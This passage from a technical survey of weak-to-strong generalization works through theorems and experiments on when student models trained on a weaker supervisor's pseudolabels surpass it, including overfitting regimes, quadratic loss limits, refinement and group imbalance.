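where n is the number of pseudolabeled inputs, σ the noise level and d the number of coordinates in a patch. If S is above some constant, overfitting is benign and the error on hard-only inputs falls exponentially as S grows. If S is below another constant, the student's error is at least 0.12 · p_h, which the paper calls harmful overfitting. The student fits its pseudolabels in both cases.

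S is the square of the ratio between two sums. The first is the hard signal, which adds up over the inputs that contain both signals, in proportion to n · p_b · ‖ν‖². The second is the combined effect of the memorized noise patches on a new input, which grows only like √n · σ²√d because the patches point in unrelated directions. Halving the share of inputs with both signals therefore requires four times as many pseudolabels to keep S the same. 1,000 inputs with 50% overlap give a larger S than 10,000 with 10%, although they contain half as many overlap inputs, because the student also memorizes the noise in the other inputs.

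Even in the harmful case, the theorem does not rule out a student that improves on its supervisor. It guarantees only that the student's error is at least 0.12 · p_h, which is lower than the supervisor's error of p_h/2.

With abundant pseudolabels, the student learns both signals before it memorizes much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point the student predicts the true label of every training input, including those with wrong pseudolabels, and is nearly perfect on new inputs. In their simulations, further training then destroyed most or all of the gain. They offer an explanation for this loss but do not prove it.

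This happens because gradient descent gives more weight to examples where the student currently disagrees with the label. Under the logistic loss, an example's weight is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the student's score in favor of the label it was given. Suppose the student scores every true label at 4. A correct pseudolabel then has a weight of 0.018 and a wrong one 0.982, so each wrong label counts as much as about 55 correct ones. The wrong labels are on hard-only inputs, and they push the student to unlearn the hard signal. With scarce data, the student can fit each wrong label by memorizing that input's noise, which leaves the hard signal mostly intact.

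The simulations used a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy. The values of S below follow from the published settings.

| Pseudolabels | S | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | The student fit every label and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | The student ended above the supervisor |
| 20,000 | 135 | The student was nearly perfect early on, then declined |

These runs broadly match the theory. However, with these settings the theorem's scarce regime ends below 114 pseudolabels, so the middle run shows benign overfitting outside the range where it is proved.

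A test on handwritten digits was less decisive. The researchers dimmed some digits to make them hard to read and surrounded all of them with noise. With 500 pseudolabels, the fully trained student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 pseudolabels, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This rise and fall in the student's advantage fits the theory, but the students' accuracy had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points across five runs.

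### When the student can repair an overfitted supervisor

Sometimes the supervisor's errors come from its own overfitting. Moniri and Hassani study this case in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus λ times the L2 penalty. The true weights have a total squared length of about 1. The supervisor learns from n_t true values with noise of variance σ², using d independent features of equal variance. Its best penalty is known to be λ* = σ²d/n_t. The student has the same features and learns from n_s pseudolabels. In the limit of large samples, the outcome depends first on the supervisor's penalty:

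- If it is λ* or more, the student never has a lower error, whatever its own penalty.
- If it is below λ* and n_s exceeds d, the student has a lower error for any small enough positive penalty.
- If it is below λ* and n_s is less than d, the student can win only if the supervisor's penalty is far enough below λ*, and only with a penalty of its own within a certain range.

The published inequality for the last case has sign errors. As printed, it would allow a gain when the supervisor's penalty is just below λ*, but the paper's error formula rules that out. In the paper's example with 500 features, 416 pseudolabels and λ* = 1, the formula gives a limit of about 0.33 for the supervisor's penalty.

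The second case is easier to work through. Take 500 features, 2,000 noisy true values, 2,000 pseudolabels and σ² = 1, so that λ* = 0.25. The formulas give these squared errors, leaving out the label noise:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Supervisor without a penalty | 0.333 |
| Student without a penalty | 0.333 |
| Student with a penalty of 0.23 | 0.263 |
| Supervisor with the best penalty | 0.236 |

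The unpenalized supervisor has fitted noise, which makes its weights too large. Their squared length is 1.33 on average instead of 1. The student's penalty, λ_s, shrinks them. With unlimited pseudolabels, this is the penalty's only effect, because the student's weights equal the supervisor's divided by 1 + λ_s.

This kind of repair lowers squared error but can't raise accuracy. Dividing every weight by the same positive number never changes the sign of a prediction, so the student would make the same classification errors as its supervisor. With fewer pseudolabels, its weights also point in a slightly worse direction.

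Moniri and Hassani then give the student a penalty that is much lighter along one direction, which represents something learned in pretraining. If that direction correlates strongly enough with the true weights, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best penalty. In the same example, with a correlation of 0.98 and a heavy penalty on every other direction, the student's error is about 0.09, against 0.236 for the supervisor. When the correlation is small, the student never beats the supervisor.

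Regularization can also be built into a model that fits every label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, analyze kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. In their setting, the capacity to memorize individual labels acts like a ridge penalty on the part of the model that learns the general rule. Early stopping helps when the model has too little of this capacity, but with the right amount, the fully trained model is better than any stopped early. They also trained image classifiers on 5,600 images of cats and dogs with true labels and 1,400 images of cars with random ones. The larger, deeper networks did best on new images of cats and dogs after fitting every random label. These results don't show that full training is safe on pseudolabels, because a supervisor's mistakes are not random.

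### Features, data or regularization?

According to Xue and colleagues, the harm depends on whether the student's main features can express the supervisor's errors. Oh and colleagues keep both models fixed and vary only the number of pseudolabels, and the fitting changes from harmful to harmless and back. In plain ridge regression, the first condition is that the supervisor was under-regularized, because otherwise the student has nothing to correct.

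The first two accounts are more compatible than they may seem, because in both, the harm depends on whether the student fits a wrong label with features that also matter on new inputs, as in the example of the ten reviews. For Xue and colleagues, the models' features determine this in advance. In the model of Oh and colleagues, it depends on the amount of data and the length of training, so a student can start with the right features and later lose them.

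The overfitting in the language models looks more like this loss of a learned signal than like memorization. It began before the students had seen any example twice, so they must have picked up patterns in the supervisor's errors. Weight decay did not help, which also suggests that overly large weights were not the main problem. One could test this explanation by increasing the number of pseudolabels for the same pair of language models and checking whether full training goes from helping the student to hurting it.

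## How large can the student's improvement be?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied a student whose only advantage over its supervisor is its size. Both are two-layer networks. The first layer is random and stays fixed, so each of its units computes a random feature of the input. Training changes only the second layer, which computes a weighted sum of these features. Student and supervisor draw their units from the same distribution, but the student has many more. Neither is pretrained.

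The predictions are numbers, and the error is squared loss, scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. The supervisor trains on unlimited true data and reaches the lowest loss possible with its number of units, so all its remaining error comes from having too few. The student starts with its second-layer weights at zero and trains on unlimited inputs labeled by the supervisor. In the proofs, the student is infinitely wide.

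### What early stopping leaves out

In the simplest version the units are linear, so each one computes a random mixture of the input's coordinates. Suppose the true value is a single coordinate, x₁, with variance 1. The input has a million other coordinates, each with variance 0.0001, and the supervisor has 10,000 units. Every unit mixes x₁ with all the other coordinates, so the supervisor can't isolate x₁. The best it can do is approximately

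0.99 · (x₁ + noise),

where the noise is a combination of the million other coordinates and has variance 0.01. The supervisor's loss is about 0.0099. Nearly all of this comes from the noise, and about 0.0001 comes from the factor of 0.99, which the supervisor uses to reduce the noise a little.

After training for a time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the supervisor's output along a coordinate with variance λ. It therefore learns x₁ ten thousand times faster than the noise. This formula gives the following losses for the example.

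| Training time | Share of signal learned | Share of noise learned | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.0040 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 0.0099 |

At time 10, the student has learned almost all of the signal and almost none of the noise. It predicts about 0.99 · x₁, so its loss is about 0.01² = 0.0001, roughly the square of the supervisor's loss. If training continues, the student learns the noise too, and its loss rises until it matches the supervisor's. This happens because the student can represent everything the supervisor outputs and has unlimited pseudolabels. The student models in Wu and Sahai's paper could safely train to the end only because they had far fewer pseudolabels than features.

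A network with ReLU units behaves similarly when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The relevant directions are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Harmonics of higher degree vary more rapidly. The student learns low degrees first, so early stopping helps if the true function consists of low degrees and the supervisor's error consists mostly of high ones. Most of the technical work in the proofs is showing that a random supervisor's error does lie mostly in the high degrees.

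Training on each example only once can act like deliberate early stopping. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed this in linear models in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, with a finite number of examples for both supervisor and student. A single pass learns the weights along high-variance input directions and leaves the other weights near their starting values. The student therefore filters out some of the noise the supervisor picked up in training, even when the two models are identical.

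### Proved and simulated gains

Let L be the supervisor's loss. For the linear network, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's loss is at most about L², apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of coordinates that the truth depends on. The theorem applies to inputs like those in the example, with a few high-variance coordinates and a great many low-variance ones.

For the ReLU network, the truth must be a polynomial of limited degree with only even powers, plus an optional linear part. As the supervisor's number of units, M, grows, the ratio of the student's loss to the supervisor's falls at least as fast as 1/√M, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The performance gap recovered, calculated from losses, therefore approaches 1. In more than 200 dimensions, the student's loss is at most about L^1.49. This last result assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that replacing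 the network's random features with Gaussian ones of the same variance doesn't change the loss. Researchers have confirmed the assumption numerically in several settings, but nobody has proved it for this one.

In simulations, the researchers gave each student its best stopping time, which requires knowing the truth, and fitted a power law to the results.

| Network | Input dimension | Student's loss |
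|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 0.76 · L^1.55 |
| ReLU | 32 | 1.18 · L^1.85 |
| ReLU | 64 | 1.20 · L^1.90 |
| Linear | Grows with the supervisor | 1.12 · L^2.03 |

The ReLU students had 16,384 units, and their supervisors had between 16 and 256. The researchers suspect that the exponent is low in 16 dimensions because the student was too small. They also consider 1.49 a loose bound, and the other exponents support that view.

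The power law also means that a student improves little on a supervisor with a high loss. On the fitted curve for 32 dimensions, a supervisor with a loss of 0.1 produces a student with a loss of about 0.017, one-sixth as much, while a supervisor with a loss of 0.7 produces one with a loss of about 0.61.

In these theorems, the supervisor's loss shrinks toward zero as the networks grow, which may make a large relative gain easier. Another theorem instead keeps the supervisor's loss fixed at L while the dimension and the number of units grow together, and bounds the student's loss by 100 · L². That bound is below L only if L is under 1%. The factor of 100 is probably an artifact of the proof, since the reasoning in the example gives a factor close to 1.

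### Why one student can't do better than a quadratic gain

The same paper proves that L² is also about the best possible result. The proof requires the training method to produce a shrinkage-optimal predictor, meaning that multiplying all its predictions by a number between 0 and 1 never brings them closer to its training target. Ordinary loss minimization does this if the model can scale its predictions down freely, because a scaled-down version that came closer to the target would have had a lower loss. Adding a convex penalty that is smallest at zero preserves the property.

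Early stopping also preserves it if training starts from zero. At any time, each component of the student's output lies between zero and the corresponding component of its target. Scaling the output down moves every component further from the target.

To see what follows, treat predictors as arrows in space. The squared length ‖f‖² is the average of f(x)² over all inputs, and ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x) · g(x). The truth y has length 1. The supervisor's predictions are ỹ and the student's are f. The student is shrinkage-optimal for its target ỹ exactly when

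‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, ỹ⟩,

which is the same as

‖f − ỹ/2‖ ≤ ‖ỹ‖/2.

The student therefore lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the supervisor. For the same reason, the supervisor lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the truth.

The supervisor's ball limits its length. Its loss is L = 1 − 2⟨ỹ, y⟩ + ‖ỹ‖², and shrinkage optimality gives ⟨ỹ, y⟩ ≥ ‖ỹ‖², so

‖ỹ‖² ≤ 1 − L.

The student's ball has its center at ỹ/2 and a radius of ‖ỹ‖/2. The student's distance from the truth is therefore at least

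‖y − ỹ/2‖ − ‖ỹ‖/2.

Expanding the first term and substituting the formula for L turns this into

√((1 + L)/2 − ‖ỹ‖²/4) − ‖ỹ‖/2.

A longer ỹ makes this distance smaller, so the best case for the student is ‖ỹ‖² = 1 − L. The distance is then [√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]/2. Squaring it gives the limit:

student's loss ≥ [√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]² / 4 ≥ (3/4) · L².

The table also gives the highest PGR that this allows, assuming that training on true labels would reduce the student's loss to zero.

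| Supervisor's loss L | Lowest possible student loss | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

A supervisor with a loss of 0.9 has barely learned anything, and its student can't learn much more. A PGR close to 1 is possible only if the supervisor is good. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that the student's loss can approach zero only if the supervisor's loss does too.

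The proof does not rely on the features being random, so the limit also applies to a student with much better features than its supervisor. In the example from Xue and colleagues, the student's main feature was the truth, and its loss was 0.16, compared with the supervisor's 0.4. In general, if a supervisor with loss L is the best predictor its features allow, a student whose only feature is the truth, y, learns to predict (1 − L) · y, and its loss is exactly L².

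A student can achieve a loss slightly below L² if its feature points a little toward the supervisor, because it then shrinks less. For L = 0.5, the best angle is about 13 degrees from the truth, which gives a loss of 0.19 instead of 0.25. This example reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter general bound is possible under the same assumptions.

The limit no longer applies if the student starts from pretrained second-layer weights, because its training then doesn't begin at zero.

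### Chains of students

If a student can reduce a loss of 0.5 to 0.19, one might expect a second student, trained on the first student's predictions, to reduce it to about 0.03. The proof doesn't directly rule this out, because the second student is shrinkage-optimal for the first student's predictions but not necessarily for the supervisor's.

However, no student can be longer than its target. From ‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, ỹ⟩ and ⟨f, ỹ⟩ ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖ỹ‖, it follows that ‖f‖ ≤ ‖ỹ‖. Every later student is therefore at most as long as the original supervisor, whose length is at most √(1 − L). Since the truth has length 1, every student in the chain satisfies

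loss ≥ [1 − √(1 − L)]² ≥ L²/4.

For supervisor losses L of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, this gives about 0.003, 0.09 and 0.47. A chain may therefore do better than a single student, but only by a constant factor, which is at most 4 for small L.

A chain can come close to this limit in principle. Suppose each student has a single feature, which points slightly closer to the truth than the previous student's. Each step turns the prediction toward the truth and shortens it very little, so a long enough chain ends up with a prediction that points at the truth and is almost as long as the supervisor's. Designing such a chain would require knowing the truth in advance. Burns and colleagues found that a chain of intermediate models helped on chess. Their result is consistent with these bounds, which allow a chain to help, and the chess models started from pretrained weights anyway.

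### When students reach the limit

Medvedev and colleagues left a gap for ReLU networks between the proved exponent of 1.49 and the limit of 2. In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette closed it for pure targets, which consist of spherical harmonics of a single degree, in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They derived formulas for both losses that do not depend on the networks' particular random units. Like the result for 1.49, their theorem for ReLU networks assumes Gaussian universality. It also assumes that the formulas closely match the actual losses as the dimension grows. The formulas matched the losses closely in simulations with up to 28 dimensions.

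In d dimensions, there are on the order of d^k harmonics of degree k, and the supervisor needs more than about d^k units to learn a target of that degree. If it has d³ units and the target has degree 2, its loss is on the order of 1/d. A student that stops training at the right time has a loss on the order of 1/d². For d = 100, these losses are 1% and 0.01%, up to constant factors. The same holds for almost any other activation function, as long as the network can represent harmonics of the target's degree.

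The older bound is weaker because it overestimates how much of the supervisor's error lies in the directions the student learns. For a target of degree k, it proves a gain only if the supervisor has more than about d^(2k) units. With d = 100 and a target of degree 2, that is 100 million units, whereas the new formulas show a gain starting at about 10,000. However, the older bound's basic guarantee holds for actual networks of any fixed dimension without the universality assumption.

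Mixed targets, which combine several degrees, can make a quadratic gain impossible. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples, each with a small degree-4 component added to a degree-2 target.

In the first case, the supervisor has d³ units, which is enough to learn degree 2 but not degree 4. The small degree-4 component makes up about 1/d of the target. The supervisor misses nearly all of it, so the student can't learn it from the supervisor's labels. Early stopping removes the supervisor's error on the main degree-2 component, but the missing part leaves the student with a loss on the order of 1/d at every stopping time. The supervisor's loss is also on the order of 1/d, so the student improves on it by at most a constant factor, even though the supervisor's loss goes to zero as d grows.

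In the second example, the supervisor has d⁵ units and can learn both components. Its loss is on the order of d⁻³, so a quadratic gain would bring the student's loss to the order of d⁻⁶. The small component's share is now only about d⁻⁵. The problem is timing, as the orders of magnitude of the student's loss show.

| Student stops after learning | Target of degree 2 only | With the small component |
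|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | d⁻⁶ | d⁻⁵ |
| Degree 4 | d⁻⁵ | d⁻⁵ |
| Degree 6 | d⁻³ | d⁻³ |

A student that stops training early misses the small component, but training long enough to learn it also teaches the student the supervisor's degree-4 errors about the main component. The best possible loss is on the order of d⁻⁵, which corresponds to an exponent of 5/3.

The student is still guaranteed a substantial gain if the supervisor has enough units for every component. If training stops after the student has learned the target's highest degree but before it starts fitting the degrees where the supervisor's errors are concentrated, the ratio of the student's loss to the supervisor's shrinks as a power of d. Most real targets are presumably mixed, and I expect the first example to be the more common obstacle, because a small supervisor is likely to miss some part of a complicated task altogether.

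### Near-perfect students of near-chance supervisors

The limit appears to contradict Wu and Sahai's result, in which a student approaches perfect accuracy with a supervisor that is barely better than chance. Medvedev and colleagues cite that work but state that a student can't reach a small error when its supervisor is only slightly better than chance. They don't explain how both results can hold, so the explanation below is an inference from the two papers' assumptions.

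The most important difference is the measure of error. Suppose the truth is always +1 or −1, and a student predicts 0.01 times the truth. Its squared loss is 0.99² ≈ 0.98, barely better than always predicting zero, but its sign is right on every input, so it is a perfect classifier.

The limit comes entirely from the length of the student's predictions, because their direction can be exactly right for any L below 1.

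The error rate can't exceed the squared loss, because every wrong sign adds at least 1 to the squared error on that input. A student with a loss of 0.02 has the wrong sign on at most 2% of inputs, but a loss of 0.98 is compatible with any error rate from zero to 98%.

In the worked case from Wu and Sahai's model with 1,000 true labels, the supervisor's accuracy was 56%, and the student's was 88% with about 8,000 pseudolabels. The same approximation puts the squared loss at about 0.99 for the supervisor's scores and about 0.9 for the student's. The student has learned most of the task as measured by accuracy but very little as measured by squared loss.

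The two papers also differ in other ways.

| | Limit of Medvedev and colleagues | Theorem of Wu and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudolabels | The supervisor's numerical predictions | Only their signs |
| Supervisor | Shrinking its predictions can't reduce its true loss | Fits a finite set of true labels exactly |
| Student | Shrinking its predictions can't bring them closer to the supervisor's across all inputs | Fits a finite set of pseudolabels exactly |

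The first row means that the limit doesn't formally cover Wu and Sahai's pseudolabels. Labels of +1 and −1 have length 1. If a share e of them is wrong, ⟨ỹ, y⟩ is 1 − 2e, so the labels are shrinkage-optimal only if none is wrong. But this can't be the main explanation, because Wu and Sahai note that training on the supervisor's numerical scores would change only constants in their results.

The other two rows matter because the definition of shrinkage optimality refers to the whole distribution of inputs. A model that fits a finite sample exactly can't improve its fit to that sample by shrinking, but shrinking might still improve its predictions on new inputs. In Wu and Sahai's model, the scores on new inputs are usually so small that shrinking them further wouldn't help. So the difference in the measure of error would probably reconcile the two results by itself.

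The limit therefore matters in practice when the student has to estimate a quantity, such as a price or a dose, but not when it only has to choose between two labels or rank two answers by their scores, because the scale of the scores doesn't affect those choices. Someone who knows the correct scale from another source, such as a few true labels, can also scale up the student's predictions to remove the part of the loss that comes from shrinkage.

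### Supervisors that have fitted noise

A second apparent conflict remains even when both results use squared loss. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also studies networks with a random first layer, but its supervisor learns from n noisy true labels with an L2 penalty. In some settings, the supervisor's loss doesn't fall at all as n grows, while the student's falls at the minimax rate, the fastest that any method can guarantee from n true labels. If the quadratic limit applied, the student's loss would also stay above a positive constant.

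The paper doesn't discuss this conflict, but it seems to arise because the supervisor isn't shrinkage-optimal. Its penalty is too small, so it has fitted noise, like the under-regularized supervisors that Moniri and Hassani studied. Suppose it predicts the truth plus unrelated noise with variance 0.5. Its loss is 0.5, but multiplying its predictions by 2/3 would reduce the loss to 0.33. The original predictions have a squared length of 1.5, but the limit requires at most 1 − L = 0.5. They contain the truth without shrinking it, so a student that filters out all the noise can reach a loss of zero.

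A student doesn't need to be larger than its supervisor to correct this kind of error. When it has unlimited pseudolabels, it must have fewer features than its supervisor, because having few features keeps it from copying the noise. If the true labels contain no noise, a student can sometimes still improve the rate, but only if it has more features than its supervisor.

No student can improve the rate if the supervisor has the best penalty and enough features for its n labels. This doesn't contradict the quadratic gains of Medvedev and colleagues, because their supervisor has unlimited true data but is optimal only for its small number of units. It would do better with more units, which the student has. In the setting of Wu, Chen and colleagues, a well-tuned supervisor is limited by the information in its n noisy labels, and pseudolabels add no information about the truth.

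These rates come from formulas that approximate the losses. The student's formula has been proved accurate in only some of the settings, including cases where the minimax rate is very slow. In simulations with 20,000-dimensional inputs, the formulas closely matched the measured losses. In one simulation, the supervisor's loss stayed flat as n grew, while a well-tuned student's loss fell at the minimax rate.

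## When does more weakly labeled data fail to remove the error?

Suppose a supervisor rates films from 0 to 10. Its ratings of comedies are one point too high on average, and each rating also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A student that estimates the average quality of comedies from n of these ratings has an expected squared error of

1² + 2²/n.

The noise contributes 0.04 with 100 ratings and 0.0004 with 10,000. The bias contributes 1 in both cases, so more labels from the same supervisor reduce the noise but not the bias.

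In the earlier theorems, the student's features or training filtered out some bias. In other models of training, the student has no way to remove it.

### A student between two biased models

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Polo and colleagues, 2024) treats a strong language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as personas. Each concept is a linear function of the input with its own weights. The goal is a model that always uses one particular concept, with weights β. The supervisor demonstrates this concept with slightly wrong weights, β_w.

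In the main example, the concept is pirate-style speech. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the supervisor, Falcon-7B, answers in the correct style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

The student minimizes its squared disagreement with the supervisor, plus a penalty for moving away from the original strong model's average weights β_o. This penalty represents the fact that fine-tuning often changes only some of a model's weights and lasts only a few passes through the data. If λ is the strength of the pull toward the original model, the student's weights are on average

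(β_w + λβ_o) / (1 + λ).

The student therefore ends up on the straight line between the supervisor and the original model. If every input coordinate has variance 1, squared error is the squared distance to β. Let E_w be the supervisor's squared error and E_o the original model's. Proposition 3.2 then gives

student's error ≥ [E_w + λ²E_o + λ(1 − p)(1 − r)] / (1 + λ)².

Here p is the original model's probability of using the desired concept, and r is the inner product of β and β_w. The proof assumes that the concepts' weights have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and that β_w is perpendicular to every wrong concept. The number of pseudolabels doesn't appear in the bound.

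For example, suppose the original model divides its answers evenly between the desired concept and one other, and the supervisor's weights are 0.8β + 0.6v, where v is a unit vector unrelated to any concept. Then E_w = 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4, E_o = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, p = 0.5 and r = 0.8.

- With no pull (λ = 0), the bound is 0.4, because the student copies the supervisor.
- With equal pull (λ = 1), the bound is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25. The actual error is 0.275, because the proof counts the last term once where the algebra gives it twice.

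No choice of λ brings the error below 0.27, even with unlimited pseudolabels. Weak-to-strong generalization is still possible, though, because with equal pull the student is better than both the supervisor and the original model.

If the supervisor has the right weights and only adds extra random noise to the labels, the student's error still goes to zero with more labels, but more slowly than with true labels. If the extra noise has four times the variance of the noise in true labels, the student needs five times as many labels to reach the same error.

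### Learning the style along with the mistakes

Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on answers that Falcon had written in pirate language, then asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". The fine-tuned model restated the task in pirate language and gave no rhymes, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed several before fine-tuning.

They also compared three ways of teaching the persona to GPT-4o-mini. In the first, the supervisor trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. In the second, every training question came with both the supervisor's answer and the strong model's own. This replaced the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which needs access to the model's weights. In the third, called refinement, the strong model rewrote the answers before training. GPT-4o graded content and style from 1 to 10 on small versions of two benchmarks. The table shows averages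 over four supervisors.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of models | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Both answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

The first two rows show the trade-off in the bound. Adding the strong model's own answers acts like a stronger pull, which preserves the content but loses most of the style.

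In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on weak solutions often made it substantially worse. Burns and colleagues compared their students with the supervisor, not with the strong model before this training. Somerstep and colleagues argue that only a gain over that original model counts as weak-to-strong generalization. This test is stricter whenever the strong model already outperforms its supervisor on the task, and I think it is more useful for deciding whether to train at all.

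### Using weak labels only to identify the concept

In the worked example, the student went wrong because it could learn the direction v, which belongs to none of the strong model's concepts. If it could only mix the two concepts the strong model already has, the mixture closest to the supervisor would put 0.9 on the desired concept and 0.1 on the other, and its error would be only 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

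Nobody can read the concepts directly out of a language model, so refinement reaches them through prompts. It has three steps:

1. Put several of the supervisor's question-and-answer pairs in the strong model's prompt.
2. Add another training question and let the strong model answer it.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on these new answers instead of the supervisor's.

For the question about Billy the Kid, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman.

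The theory assumes that the strong model weighs each concept by how well that concept predicts the supervisor's answers in the prompt. In the worked example, with noise of variance 1, each pair multiplies the odds for the right concept by about 2.2 on average. Ten pairs typically give odds of about 3,000 to 1, though the odds vary a lot between samples. The strong model then answers with its own version of the concept, so the supervisor's mistake along v never enters the new labels.

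Theorem 4.3 bounds the error of a student trained on n refined answers, up to a constant factor, by

dσ²/n + [(1 − p)/p] · exp(−m · r²/(36σ²)),

where d is the number of input coordinates, σ² is the noise variance and m is the number of pairs in the prompt. Both terms can go to zero. The guaranteed rate in m is much slower than the typical one in the example, but it is still exponential.

This requires the strong model to have the right concept already, and the supervisor's flawed answers must fit that concept better than any other. The paper reports a case where this seems to have failed. The goal was to represent women better in stories about male-dominated professions, and the training data were biographies of famous women with deliberately inserted factual errors. The strong model inferred harmful values from these examples because the errors misrepresented the women's accomplishments.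 The researchers then asked it to improve each biography without inferring anything.

### Why refinement stops short

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) extends the model beyond linear functions. It shows that both training on weak labels and refinement generally leave an error that more data doesn't remove.

For weak training, the reason is the same as before: averaging two biased models gives the right answer only if their biases happen to cancel. (The published bound is missing a square on one coefficient, but this conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

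In refinement, the remaining error comes from uncertainty about which concept is correct. With only two pairs in the prompt, the odds in the worked example are typically about 5 to 1 in favor of the correct concept, so the wrong one still gets about a sixth of the weight. Relabeling a million questions with such prompts would leave the same bias in the labels.

The later result does not contradict the earlier theorem, in which the error of refinement goes to zero, because the earlier theorem lets the number of pairs in each prompt grow and the later result keeps it fixed. Longer prompts help as long as the right concept explains the supervisor's answers best, but if another concept explains them better, longer prompts increase the strong model's confidence in the wrong one.

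### An ideal procedure

The 2025 paper also describes a procedure whose error does go to zero. It uses what the paper calls deconvolution to separate the supervisor's information about which concepts to use from the supervisor's flawed version of those concepts.

1. Fit a mixture to outputs of the original strong model and of the weak model before alignment. This estimates what each concept looks like in each model.
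2. Fit another mixture to the aligned supervisor's labels. This estimates how often each concept should occur.
3. Match each concept in the supervisor's labels to the most similar one from the first step.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each concept with the frequency from the supervisor's labels.

Suppose the strong model talks like a pirate in 1% of its answers and the supervisor does so in all of them. The procedure produces a model that always talks like a pirate, as the supervisor does, with content drawn from the strong model's own pirate answers.

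The proof requires each set of concepts to produce a distinct distribution of outputs. The supervisor's version of each concept must also be closer to that concept than to any other. At the rates the paper cites, halving the error in the estimated concepts takes between 4 and 256 times as much data, depending on the type of mixture.

Somerstep and colleagues present the procedure as a proof that better methods are possible in principle, and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Fitting a mixture to everything a language model can write is far harder than fitting one to a few linear functions, and it isn't clear what the separate concepts in a set of mathematical solutions would be. For one model of language, the proof also requires that each hidden state can produce a word that no other state can.

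They did test a simplified version of the procedure on a persona task. They clustered the strong model's answers, found the cluster most similar to the supervisor's answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas weak training reduced accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly. But they assumed that the strong model's data already contained good answers in the right persona, so the procedure only had to find them.

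An experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared weak training and refinement with training on solutions written by GPT-4o, which stood in for true labels. Three small models, each fine-tuned on correct solutions, supervised the student, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Weak training did not improve the student's reasoning. Refinement did better than weak training but worse than training on the GPT-4o solutions. This gap doesn't show how much deconvolution could add, because GPT-4o is stronger than the student and its solutions may contain skills that the student's own concepts lack.

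### When groups are unevenly represented

A supervisor's random error can also turn into bias, because noise in its training labels makes its weights slightly wrong, and those weights are fixed once training ends. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how this affects students when some kinds of input are rare. For example, photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so animals on the unexpected background form a minority group.

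Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's labeled training data, b its share of the unlabeled data, and t its share of the test data. Both models can represent the truth, so all error comes from noise in the supervisor's labels. Suppose the student represents the groups with features unrelated to the supervisor's and has unlimited pseudolabels. Up to a common factor, the theorems give

- supervisor's error: h + (t − a)²D,
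- student's error: 1 + (b − a)²D.

The number h is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses, and D measures how far apart the groups are in those features. The common factor shrinks as the supervisor gets more true labels, but not as the student gets more pseudolabels.

The student's error is lowest when b equals a, meaning that the unlabeled data have the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data. With that mix, the supervisor's group-related errors on the minority and the majority cancel on average. A student without access to the supervisor's group features learns only the average error. If the unlabeled data have a different mix, the errors no longer cancel, and the student learns the error that remains.

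With a = 0.4, t = 0.5, h = 3 and D = 40, the supervisor's error is 3.4. The student's error depends on the unlabeled data.

| Minority share b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

At b = 0.1, the student is worse than its supervisor even with unlimited pseudolabels. According to the paper, this happens whenever D exceeds 12.5(h − 1), which is 25 here.

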